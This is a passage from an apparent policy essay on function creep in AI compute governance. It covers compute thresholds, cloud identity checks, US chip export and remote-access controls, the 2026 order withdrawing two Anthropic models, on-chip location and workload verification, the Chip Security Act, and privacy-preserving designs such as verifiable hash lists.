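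Their main answer is to keep the scope narrow. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules confined to them would leave almost everyone's computers unaffected. They also propose giving regulators as little information as possible, ideally a single bit showing whether a computation complied with the rules. They recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year and writing safeguards such as public consultation and judicial review into statute where possible.

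A narrow scope is hard to keep, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability, and each operation gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. Suppose the operations needed for a given ability halve every year and the price of an operation halves every two years. Four years later, the same ability takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and costs $1.6 million. A regulator worried about that ability then has to lower the threshold and check many more developers, including university laboratories. Even if the threshold stays the same, the scope will widen as budgets grow and more companies cross it. Sastry and colleagues attribute this last objection to sceptics, and reply in part that only a few developers will be able to afford the most capable models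 of any given year.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order targeted hackers who rented American servers for an attack and moved on before investigators could trace them.

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 extended the plan to AI training. Cloud companies would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their services to train a very large model. The order provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024 the department published a draft rule covering both duties.

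Sastry and colleagues thought that checks on direct buyers of this much computing power would barely affect consumers' privacy. Cloud companies could rely on information they already had, such as the number and type of chips a customer rented. This reasoning fits the 2023 addition better than the original plan, which had no size threshold and would have covered a foreigner renting one small server.

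The addition extended the checks from criminals, such as hackers who rent servers to break into hospitals, to foreign companies that train large models and may be doing nothing illegal. The drafters connected the two by referring to models that could help with cyberattacks. This is arguably a change in kind, but the government announced it and asked for comments, so it is not function creep in Koops's sense. The proposal was still a draft when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so, like Apple's scanner and the EU's detection orders, it is only evidence of demand.

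The revocation removed the instruction about AI training but left Trump's own order of 2021 in place. An export rule issued a week earlier had also directed cloud providers to ask, in certain cases, whether a customer intended to export a trained model, and to apply for a licence if so (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). A year later, identity checks became a condition of some licences to sell advanced chips to China. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026).

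Officials have turned to the same tool to trace hackers, watch AI training and enforce chip controls. This fits de Vries's argument that policy makers reach for instruments that already exist. It gives weaker support to the premise that the first use made the later ones easier, because the 2021 plan had produced no working system to reuse, and the licence conditions rest on export law, which would have allowed them without the plan.

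### From selling chips to renting them out

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Officials justified this by pointing to China's military modernisation, weapons development and human rights abuses. The scope of the controls has moved in both directions since then:

| Date | What changed | Direction |
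|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Licences for sales to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or with a parent there, wherever they operate; notification for a few high-end gaming chips | Wider |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide, in tiers, and controls on some model weights | Wider |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Narrower |
| January 2026 | Conditions for licensing some chip sales to China, with checks on remote users | Mixed |
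| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely; five more countries; most of the Diffusion Rule formally rescinded | Mixed |

In 2023 the controls shifted from covering a place to covering a type of company. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters needed a licence to sell controlled chips to a firm with a Chinese parent, wherever that firm was located. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, because dropping the Diffusion Rule had left doubt about it.

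Chinese companies could still rent the chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A firm that could not buy a chip for a data centre in Shanghai could therefore use an identical one in Malaysia over the internet.

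The rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by requiring an exporter to get a licence to supply the chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. It does not classify renting as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, summed across linked data centres. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800, which makes the threshold equal to about 760 H100s.

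That is far below the scale that concerned the drafters of the 2023 order. At 30% of peak speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume in their estimate, 760 of the chips would take about 14 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The new rule therefore covers ordinary commercial use of AI by a large Chinese company as well as the training of the largest models.

The rule also applies if a data centre operator begins serving Chinese companies years after buying the chips, so operators have to keep monitoring their customers. Data centres already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will divert the chips, unless the customer is a qualifying American-owned one. The lawmakers who introduced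 the Chip Security Act in 2025 also wanted a technical check to verify the location of exported chips.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. This is a good reason, because a ban on buying achieves little if the same customer can rent instead. By this account, the government is using a new measure for its original purpose. In Sweden, better technology had widened surveillance under an unchanged law, whereas in the United States, cloud computing weakened the control that the 2022 rule was meant to provide, so BIS extended the rule.

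The purpose of the controls may also have changed. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power to develop and deploy leading AI models "for military and civilian purposes". If that is accurate, controls that officials first defended mainly as a response to weapons and repression now also serve a new purpose, holding back a rival economy. The evidence is limited, because this is a law firm's description and the 2022 rule already affected civilian buyers. The controls have clearly expanded in other ways, especially in the people they cover.

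*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that overly strict controls deprive American firms of revenue they need for their next products and encourage buyers to turn to other suppliers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals "contestable". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

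### The rule that was withdrawn

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a wide control can be reversed. BIS issued it in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries. It would also have required licences to export certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule's main requirements, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

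Industry and allied governments had protested, and the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". No court was involved. The objectors were powerful, as they were when Anthropic retreated from its 30-day retention rule.

The government abandoned the rule's licensing system, but when BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, it kept the provision that makes the controls on foreign-made chips produced with American technology apply worldwide.

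### The order to withdraw two models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, without a licence.

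Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The fear was that foreign intelligence services could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but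 said this should happen through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Existing regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Letters of this kind are fairly routine for chip exports, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, but they usually name particular foreign customers, whereas this one applied to every foreigner in the world.

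According to Mayer Brown, the directive was also new in two ways. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its own published opinions on remote access. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

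On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to impose the controls, so the department could use the same reasoning on another model.

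### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI's next release suggested that the episode had consequences beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. It made the model generally available in July, after the administration approved the release. In early August, officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. His later article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers.

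Analysts with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The free-market R Street Institute called the directive the "mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the government had regulated AI with export law, which was not designed for that, instead of with a new statute.

There is a reasonable case for the government's action. Conner concedes that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) suggests that it may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. If a model can write working attack code for anyone with an account, it is dangerous whether or not a file crosses a border. Export law may also have been the only tool available at short notice.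 *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) observes that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies.

This is the closest of the three cases to function creep. Officials used a power over transfers to foreigners, and Americans lost access to the product as well. Approval before release then became normal practice, at least for two companies. The withdrawal was not imperceptible, since it made headlines within hours, but the government's insistence that nothing had changed in kind fits Koops's definition. The executive order still says that there is no licensing, and the framework is secret, so the public cannot properly debate the change. As with Singapore's contact-tracing data and the British blocking orders, an older general power covered the new use, and no legislature voted on it.

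A second possible purpose, retaliation, is harder to prove. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Several critics suspect that the June directive continued this quarrel, and the timing and the lack of published criteria support them. But the government also asked OpenAI to delay a release, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, which both weaken the case. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a reprisal. Conner imagines a president using the same discretion to give one political party early access to a model before an election.

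BIS could have used a more open method. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish the technical features that make a model a concern, in a category of the export regulations meant for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know the threshold. In November 2026 BIS instead deleted the published category for model weights along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. Its written rules now cover AI models less than they did in January 2025, although the June letter had shown that the department could do a lot without them.

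## Verification mechanisms built into AI chips

Export licences rely on sellers and data centre operators to report honestly where chips go and who uses them. An on-chip mechanism could give a regulator some of that information directly, or enforce a limit. No government yet requires AI chips to carry one, although a bill before the American Congress in December 2026 would take the first step towards that. As with Apple's scanner, the proposals and prototypes are evidence of what people could do with such mechanisms and what some people want to do with them, but not of how well limits hold in practice.

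### From a location to a switch

Engineers and lawmakers have discussed four main kinds of mechanism. The table starts with the one that reveals and controls least.

| Mechanism | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can stop | What the next step would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Roughly where the chip is | Nothing | Access to the chip's work, probably through new firmware or hardware |
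| Workload verification | Something about the computation, such as the size of a training run | Nothing | A rule that blocks work instead of reporting it |
| Usage limits or licences | Whether the chip is within its limit | Work beyond the limit | A refusal to renew the licence |
| Remote disabling | Possibly nothing | Everything, at once | – |

Workload verification needs evidence that the chip's owner cannot forge. In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a short fingerprint of a model's weights during training. The developer would later give an inspector an account of the whole training run, and the inspector would rerun a few segments to check that each one led from one recorded state to the next. This could confirm how much computing the run had used, but the inspector would need a secure place to do it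 because the account contains the developer's trade secrets.

A usage licence can give its issuer much more control over a chip while revealing much less about how the chip is used. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, for example, performs about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations in 30 days. A licence for that many operations would keep the chip going for a month, after which the owner would need another. The issuer would never have to know what the chip was computing, but could stop every chip in a country within a month by not issuing new licences.

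### Timing a reply

Location verification usually works by timing a signal. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 ms, the signal travelled for at most 2 ms each way, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables bend and equipment adds delay. The messages contain only a random number and a signature, so they reveal nothing about the chip's work.

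A dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply might mean a distant chip or a congested network. For example, a server in Singapore might check a chip that should also be in Singapore. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, could not answer through fibre in less than about 20 ms, so a 4 ms reply rules out Hainan. The method is weaker near a border. A 4 ms reply to a server in Hanoi would show only that the chip was within about 400 km, which includes the Chinese city of Nanning. Only a reply in little more than 1 ms would prove that the chip was still in Vietnam. A chip on a straight radio link could be farther away for the same reply time, because radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre.

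*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a server is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. Supporters cite an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). That requires a reply within 0.8 ms, and therefore a server close to every data centre where an owner might lawfully keep chips.

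CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, published the most careful assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. The researchers compared several methods and found timed signals, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible. The cost would be manageable but not trivial. They expect the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think its significant shortcomings have had too little attention. They recommend letting companies try different methods before BIS mandates any, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

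Chip smuggling is serious enough to justify some effort to stop it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says BIS lacks the resources to track smuggled chips through a supply chain that spans many countries. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024. CSET cautions that nobody knows the exact volume.

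Timing software of this kind cannot see what the chip computes, so, in the terms of Volokh's cost-lowering slope, converting it to check workloads would be expensive. But its use can expand without any new engineering. An official can add a country to the list of forbidden destinations as easily as a hash list's curator can add a picture, and the same servers would then enforce the addition. The identity keys, the duty to report and any register of owners would also remain useful to anyone who wanted to introduce another mechanism.

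### What a location leaves out

Somebody will probably want more than a chip's location, because location answers only part of the question that export officials ask. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, a stronger claim than CSET's research supports.

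The point about context is harder to answer. A chip that stays in Malaysia passes every location check even if a firm in Shanghai uses it remotely, which is the kind of use BIS targeted in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Officials enforcing that rule have good reason to want the chip to identify its user or its workload as well. One of the conditions for function creep that Dekkers collected is unmet demand for a function, and here the demand comes from the original purpose of the controls rather than from an unrelated agency.

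### A chip with rules that can change

The most developed design for the more powerful mechanisms is a 2025 proposal by James Petrie and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A secure enclosure protects the AI chip from physical tampering. Inside the enclosure, a second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, monitors how the owner uses the AI chip. In one version, data entering and leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can hold data back as well as inspect them. It follows a ruleset, a list of conditions that an authorised party can update by signing a new version.

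A ruleset might forbid training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless the developer has completed a safety test. A run of that size takes thousands of chips, so their guarantee processors would have to keep a joint count. When the count reached the limit, they would check for a signed certificate from the test and stop the run if there was none. Under a less strict ruleset, they would let the run continue and produce a signed statement of its size. In either case, an outsider could trust the result without seeing the model or its training data. Two rival countries might accept this arrangement even if neither would accept the other's inspectors.

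The design does not specify who may change the rules. If the owner may change them, a cloud company could adopt rules to prove something to its customers and later drop them. If only the manufacturer may, owners would have to trust its updates, as iPhone users would have had to trust Apple's. A single government with the signing key could impose rules on every owner, including those in other countries. Petrie and colleagues also consider international agreements under which several states would have to approve an update. If four of five states had to sign, no state could widen the rules alone, but any two could block an urgent correction.

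There is a good reason to let somebody change the thresholds. Developers need less computing each year for the same ability, so a fixed threshold would soon apply to the wrong training runs. Chips also stay in service for years, and policy on AI has changed several times within the life of one generation of hardware. But whoever can lower the threshold could use the same kind of update to make the processor refuse work for a sanctioned company, a commercial rival or a political movement. The flexibility that makes the design useful for AI policy would therefore also allow function creep. Most of the expense is in the hardware, so once every chip has it, adding a use costs little more than writing a rule.

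Petrie and colleagues want the system to be open source, so that anybody could read the rules. This is an advantage over Apple's secret hash list and OpenAI's partly unpublished policies, because undisclosed changes would be much harder to make. Announced changes would be no harder to make. The advantage also depends on being able to check that the chips in a data centre match the published design.

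### Keeping the owner out

It is uncertain whether anyone can build such a chip securely. Most security technology protects an owner from outsiders, but these mechanisms must resist the owner, who may be a government with its own laboratories and years to work on the chip. Even the simple timing check fails if a smuggler extracts a chip's secret key, because a cheap computer near the landmark server can then answer on behalf of a chip thousands of kilometres away.

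Existing protections have failed against much weaker attackers. In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. With the keys they could forge the signed statements that such processors use to prove they are running approved software. Most proposals for on-chip verification rely on the same kind of statement.

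In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how states could check one another's compliance. Security features built into chips are only one of the six largely independent approaches they describe, which also include monitoring devices attached from outside and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They found that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies, and that states could not rely on them without significant progress on unsolved research problems. They also called for guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power.

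Function creep can do harm even when a mechanism's security is weak. A mechanism that a determined state can defeat still binds a university, a small company or a country without chip laboratories, so an expanded rule would fall mainly on owners who were never the reason for it. A thief who obtained the signing key for a remote switch could also use it to shut down data centres all over the world.

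### The Chip Security Act in 2025 and 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. Lawmakers have rewritten it several times, and the versions show which expansions they planned and which they gave up.

Under the first version of the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have had 180 days from the law's passage to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip had been moved, passed to another user or tampered with. Within a year, the Secretary would have assessed other mechanisms to add, including "workload verification" and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. The aims included better enforcement of export law, but also "any national security or foreign policy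 objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate. The Secretary would then have had to require any mechanism found suitable in the assessment.

This bill set out most of the steps from checking a chip's location to switching it off. By Koops's definition it was not function creep, because anyone could read the plan. But purpose limitation works only if the stated purpose rules out some uses, and the bill allowed almost any use by letting the Secretary choose the foreign policy objective. Supporters could truthfully describe the bill as a way to find smuggled chips, even though it left the later steps to one official. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing it down or installing a kill switch.

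A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already allowed audits and certifications as alternatives to timed signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, gave a narrow reason for the bill, to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military. In late June Huizenga offered another revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

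| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification, within 180 days | A mechanism that can show illegal diversion, within a year, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, within a year, but only as far as it fits the Secretary's own recommendations |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within a year | Optional for the Secretary to require |
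| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adding those mechanisms | The Secretary must, if they are appropriate | The Secretary may | The Secretary may |

Laiba Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill, quotes much of the committee version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and suspects that industry pressure caused the delays. She calculates that, in the worst case, improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes.

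The June amendment kept the longer deadlines and narrowed the purposes. It removed the open-ended foreign policy objective from the aims of the study, which now concern export law, diversion and smuggling, along with American technological leadership and smooth implementation. It no longer mentions workload verification or ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. It covers only products for data centres, which leaves out gaming chips, and does not apply to chips inside the United States.

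The Secretary could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation, and a workload check would fit that description. The forbidden destinations are countries under an American arms embargo and any other country that the Secretary names. The Secretary could also demand different mechanisms from different regions or companies in light of "foreign policy objectives", a phrase that had been removed from another clause.

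The first version, from 2025, required only export licence holders to supply information for a government record of each chip's location and user. The amendment would let the Secretary demand this information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically guarding an exported chip. It also adopts a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts official decisions from most of the usual judicial review, which would make an expansion harder to challenge in court.

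Keeping the record is optional, and Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. A treaty might be worthwhile, but verifying one is not the bill's purpose. A supporter is therefore proposing a second use for the data before the system exists. This is modest evidence of demand for other uses, and it comes from someone with no official power.

### Nvidia, China and the kill-switch clause

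The possibility of such mechanisms caused tension with China long before Congress voted on them. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls from American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had any. In an article that August, CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, said the American bill included provisions for a remote kill switch. This was an exaggeration, because the bill itself did not call for one. But the Secretary would have had to study ways to modify smuggled chips and then require any that proved appropriate, and the American Center for Cybersecurity Policy also thought this could lead to a kill switch.

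China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave the regulator another motive to cast doubt on Nvidia's. The episode still resembles the World Food Programme's deal with Palantir, in which people feared that the system used their data in a way it did not. A foreign buyer cannot easily tell whether a chip only reports its location or does more, and may reasonably assume the worst.

Nvidia told the Chinese authorities that its chips had no backdoors, and a few days later it published a general objection to building them, arguing that any hidden control would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without conditions, but its security argument is sound for mechanisms that can stop a chip. The argument is much weaker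 against tracking a chip by timing a signal, and the company seems to know this. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course implement the tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had publicly called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

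The Action Fund answers that it doesn't want kill switches either and that the bill forbids them. It quotes a clause under which nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The group adds that a timed signal could run as a software update under the owner's control, without access to the computation. It also says that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

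The clause does less than the Action Fund claims. Under the June amendment, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch. This removes any duty to require one but does not ban the Secretary from doing so. An explicit ban would have been shorter and much stronger.

Supporters could fairly reply that a Secretary would struggle to use this section to require kill switches, because it names them as something it does not require. But the same list also leaves the Secretary's powers under every other law unchanged. About two weeks before Huizenga offered the amendment, the Commerce Department had used such powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The assurance about location data is similarly weak, because the Secretary could verify locations directly and keep the record of chips and their users.

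By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November senators were considering three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, for their version. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive from both parties and to doubts about whether the company's leadership had complied with export law. The bills had been in preparation for months before the controversy created an opportunity to advance them, which fits the pattern Dahl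 and Sætnan describe when they list a political change among the conditions for function creep.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, because location checks cannot address remote access. The House had not yet voted on the text but could do so that week.

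### How far the Clipper comparison holds

Critics of the bill, including CGTN, often compare it with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought the devices, and the government abandoned the programme.

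The Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip because location checks need no new hardware, cannot read anybody's data and would follow a public process that companies control, whereas the Clipper chip's algorithm was secret. The first two points are correct and important for location checks that time a signal. A government learns far less from knowing that a chip is in Malaysia than from listening to a telephone call.

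Those differences shrink as the mechanisms become more powerful. Workload verification requires access to information about the computation, and a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure is new hardware that the owner cannot remove. A chip that obeys signed commands from outside closely resembles Clipper. It would give the holder of a key power over equipment that belongs to someone else, and it would have to resist owners with strong reasons to break it. Splitting Clipper's key between two US government agencies did not win the trust of American buyers in the 1990s. Foreign buyers of American chips have even less reason to accept such an arrangement, which is one argument for giving the signing power to several states.

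## Designs and laws that keep a system to its purpose

Dividing a signing key among several states is one way to keep an AI chip to its agreed rules. Engineers, lawmakers and the bodies that run monitoring systems can choose from many other restraints. Each covers only some of the seven dimensions of expansion, and someone, such as a programmer, a judge or a parliament, can always lift it.

### Collecting less and doing less

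The most durable restraint is to have no central store of data. Apple and Google's exposure notification software worked this way and left health ministries with no record of contacts for the police to request. This design limits both who can receive data and how long they are kept. To remove the restraint, someone has to build a collection system and then wait for it to gather data. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) argues that once an organisation has collected data, it is difficult to constrain what the organisation does with them. Its example is Pakistan, where the authorities linked the national identity system to criminal databases to help investigators.

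Aid agencies have a harder problem, because they must check whether somebody has already registered. *Janus* (2023) describes a system that finds duplicates without the obvious tool, one large biometric database like the World Food Programme's SCOPE. An attacker who takes over any one of the parties running the system learns nothing about the recipients, and no outsider can query it without the aid organisation. A militia that seized a registration station would therefore need to capture a second party to learn anything about the recipients.

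Processing data on the user's own device does not by itself limit what a system can be used for. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy-enhancing technologies, argues that client-side scanning sends information from every device, because the absence of a report shows that a phone holds nothing on the list of content being searched for. Whoever controls the list can therefore learn something about every user.

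Restricting what the software can do with a match is a stronger limit. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google design in which a phone that finds a listed file blocks it or warns the user, but doesn't automatically report it to anyone. This keeps reports from going to new recipients and prevents most of the consequences a match could have for the user. The design also uses cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, so an attacker can't craft an innocent picture that triggers a match.

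Exact matching and blocking without reporting both have drawbacks. Changing a single pixel defeats an exact match, and a child-protection body would object that blocking a picture does nothing to find the child in it. Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should adopt their protocols. Whoever writes the software updates could also add a reporting function later. A chip with a location check built into its circuits would be harder to change than one that accepts new signed rulesets.

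### Proofs about a hidden list

Hash lists have to stay secret, which is why users could not check what Apple's scanner would look for. Two of the Princeton researchers who built a similar scanner and then advised against it later worked on this problem. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, present protocols that prove three facts about a scanner without revealing its list:

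| What the protocol establishes | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named outside groups have approved the list | The public | Whether those groups looked carefully, or looked at all |
| A particular lawful picture is not on the list | The public | Every picture that nobody thought to ask about |
| A user's pictures matched falsely | That user, after a delay | The privacy already lost |

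Apple's design makes it possible to prove that an image is not on the list. Every entry in Apple's table was a blinded value αH(x), where x is the hash of a listed image and only Apple knows α. Suppose a campaign group wants to know that a protest photograph with hash y is not listed. The company publishes αH(y), along with a standard proof that it used the same α as in its public value L = αG. Anyone can then search the table for αH(y). If the value is missing, the photograph is not listed, and nobody has learned α or the hashes of the listed images.

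This proof covers one exact hash, so an edited copy of the photograph needs a separate proof. The company also cannot answer every request, because an offender could submit abuse images and learn from each refusal which ones were on the list. Someone also has to guess which picture to ask about, just as an auditor of Jain and colleagues' doctored scanner had to know whom to look for.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing private matching systems. Finding the outside groups is a bigger obstacle than computing power, because they would need legal permission to view the images, which no private American body except NCMEC has. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully resolve doubts about either the list or the software.

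The Google design adds proofs of where each entry came from. Every curator signs its entries, and the operator arranges the whole list in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root remains. Phones can compare this root, as in Apple's plan. To show that an entry belongs to the published list, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. For a list of 538,922 files, the size of the one Concentrix audited, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

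A user who thinks a block is wrong can take the resulting proof to a judge or a journalist, who can use public information to confirm that a particular curator signed the entry. Thomas and colleagues assume that curators might break the rules but do not want to be caught. That assumption would not hold for a curator who answers to a government that is happy to censor openly.

### Access that leaves a public trace

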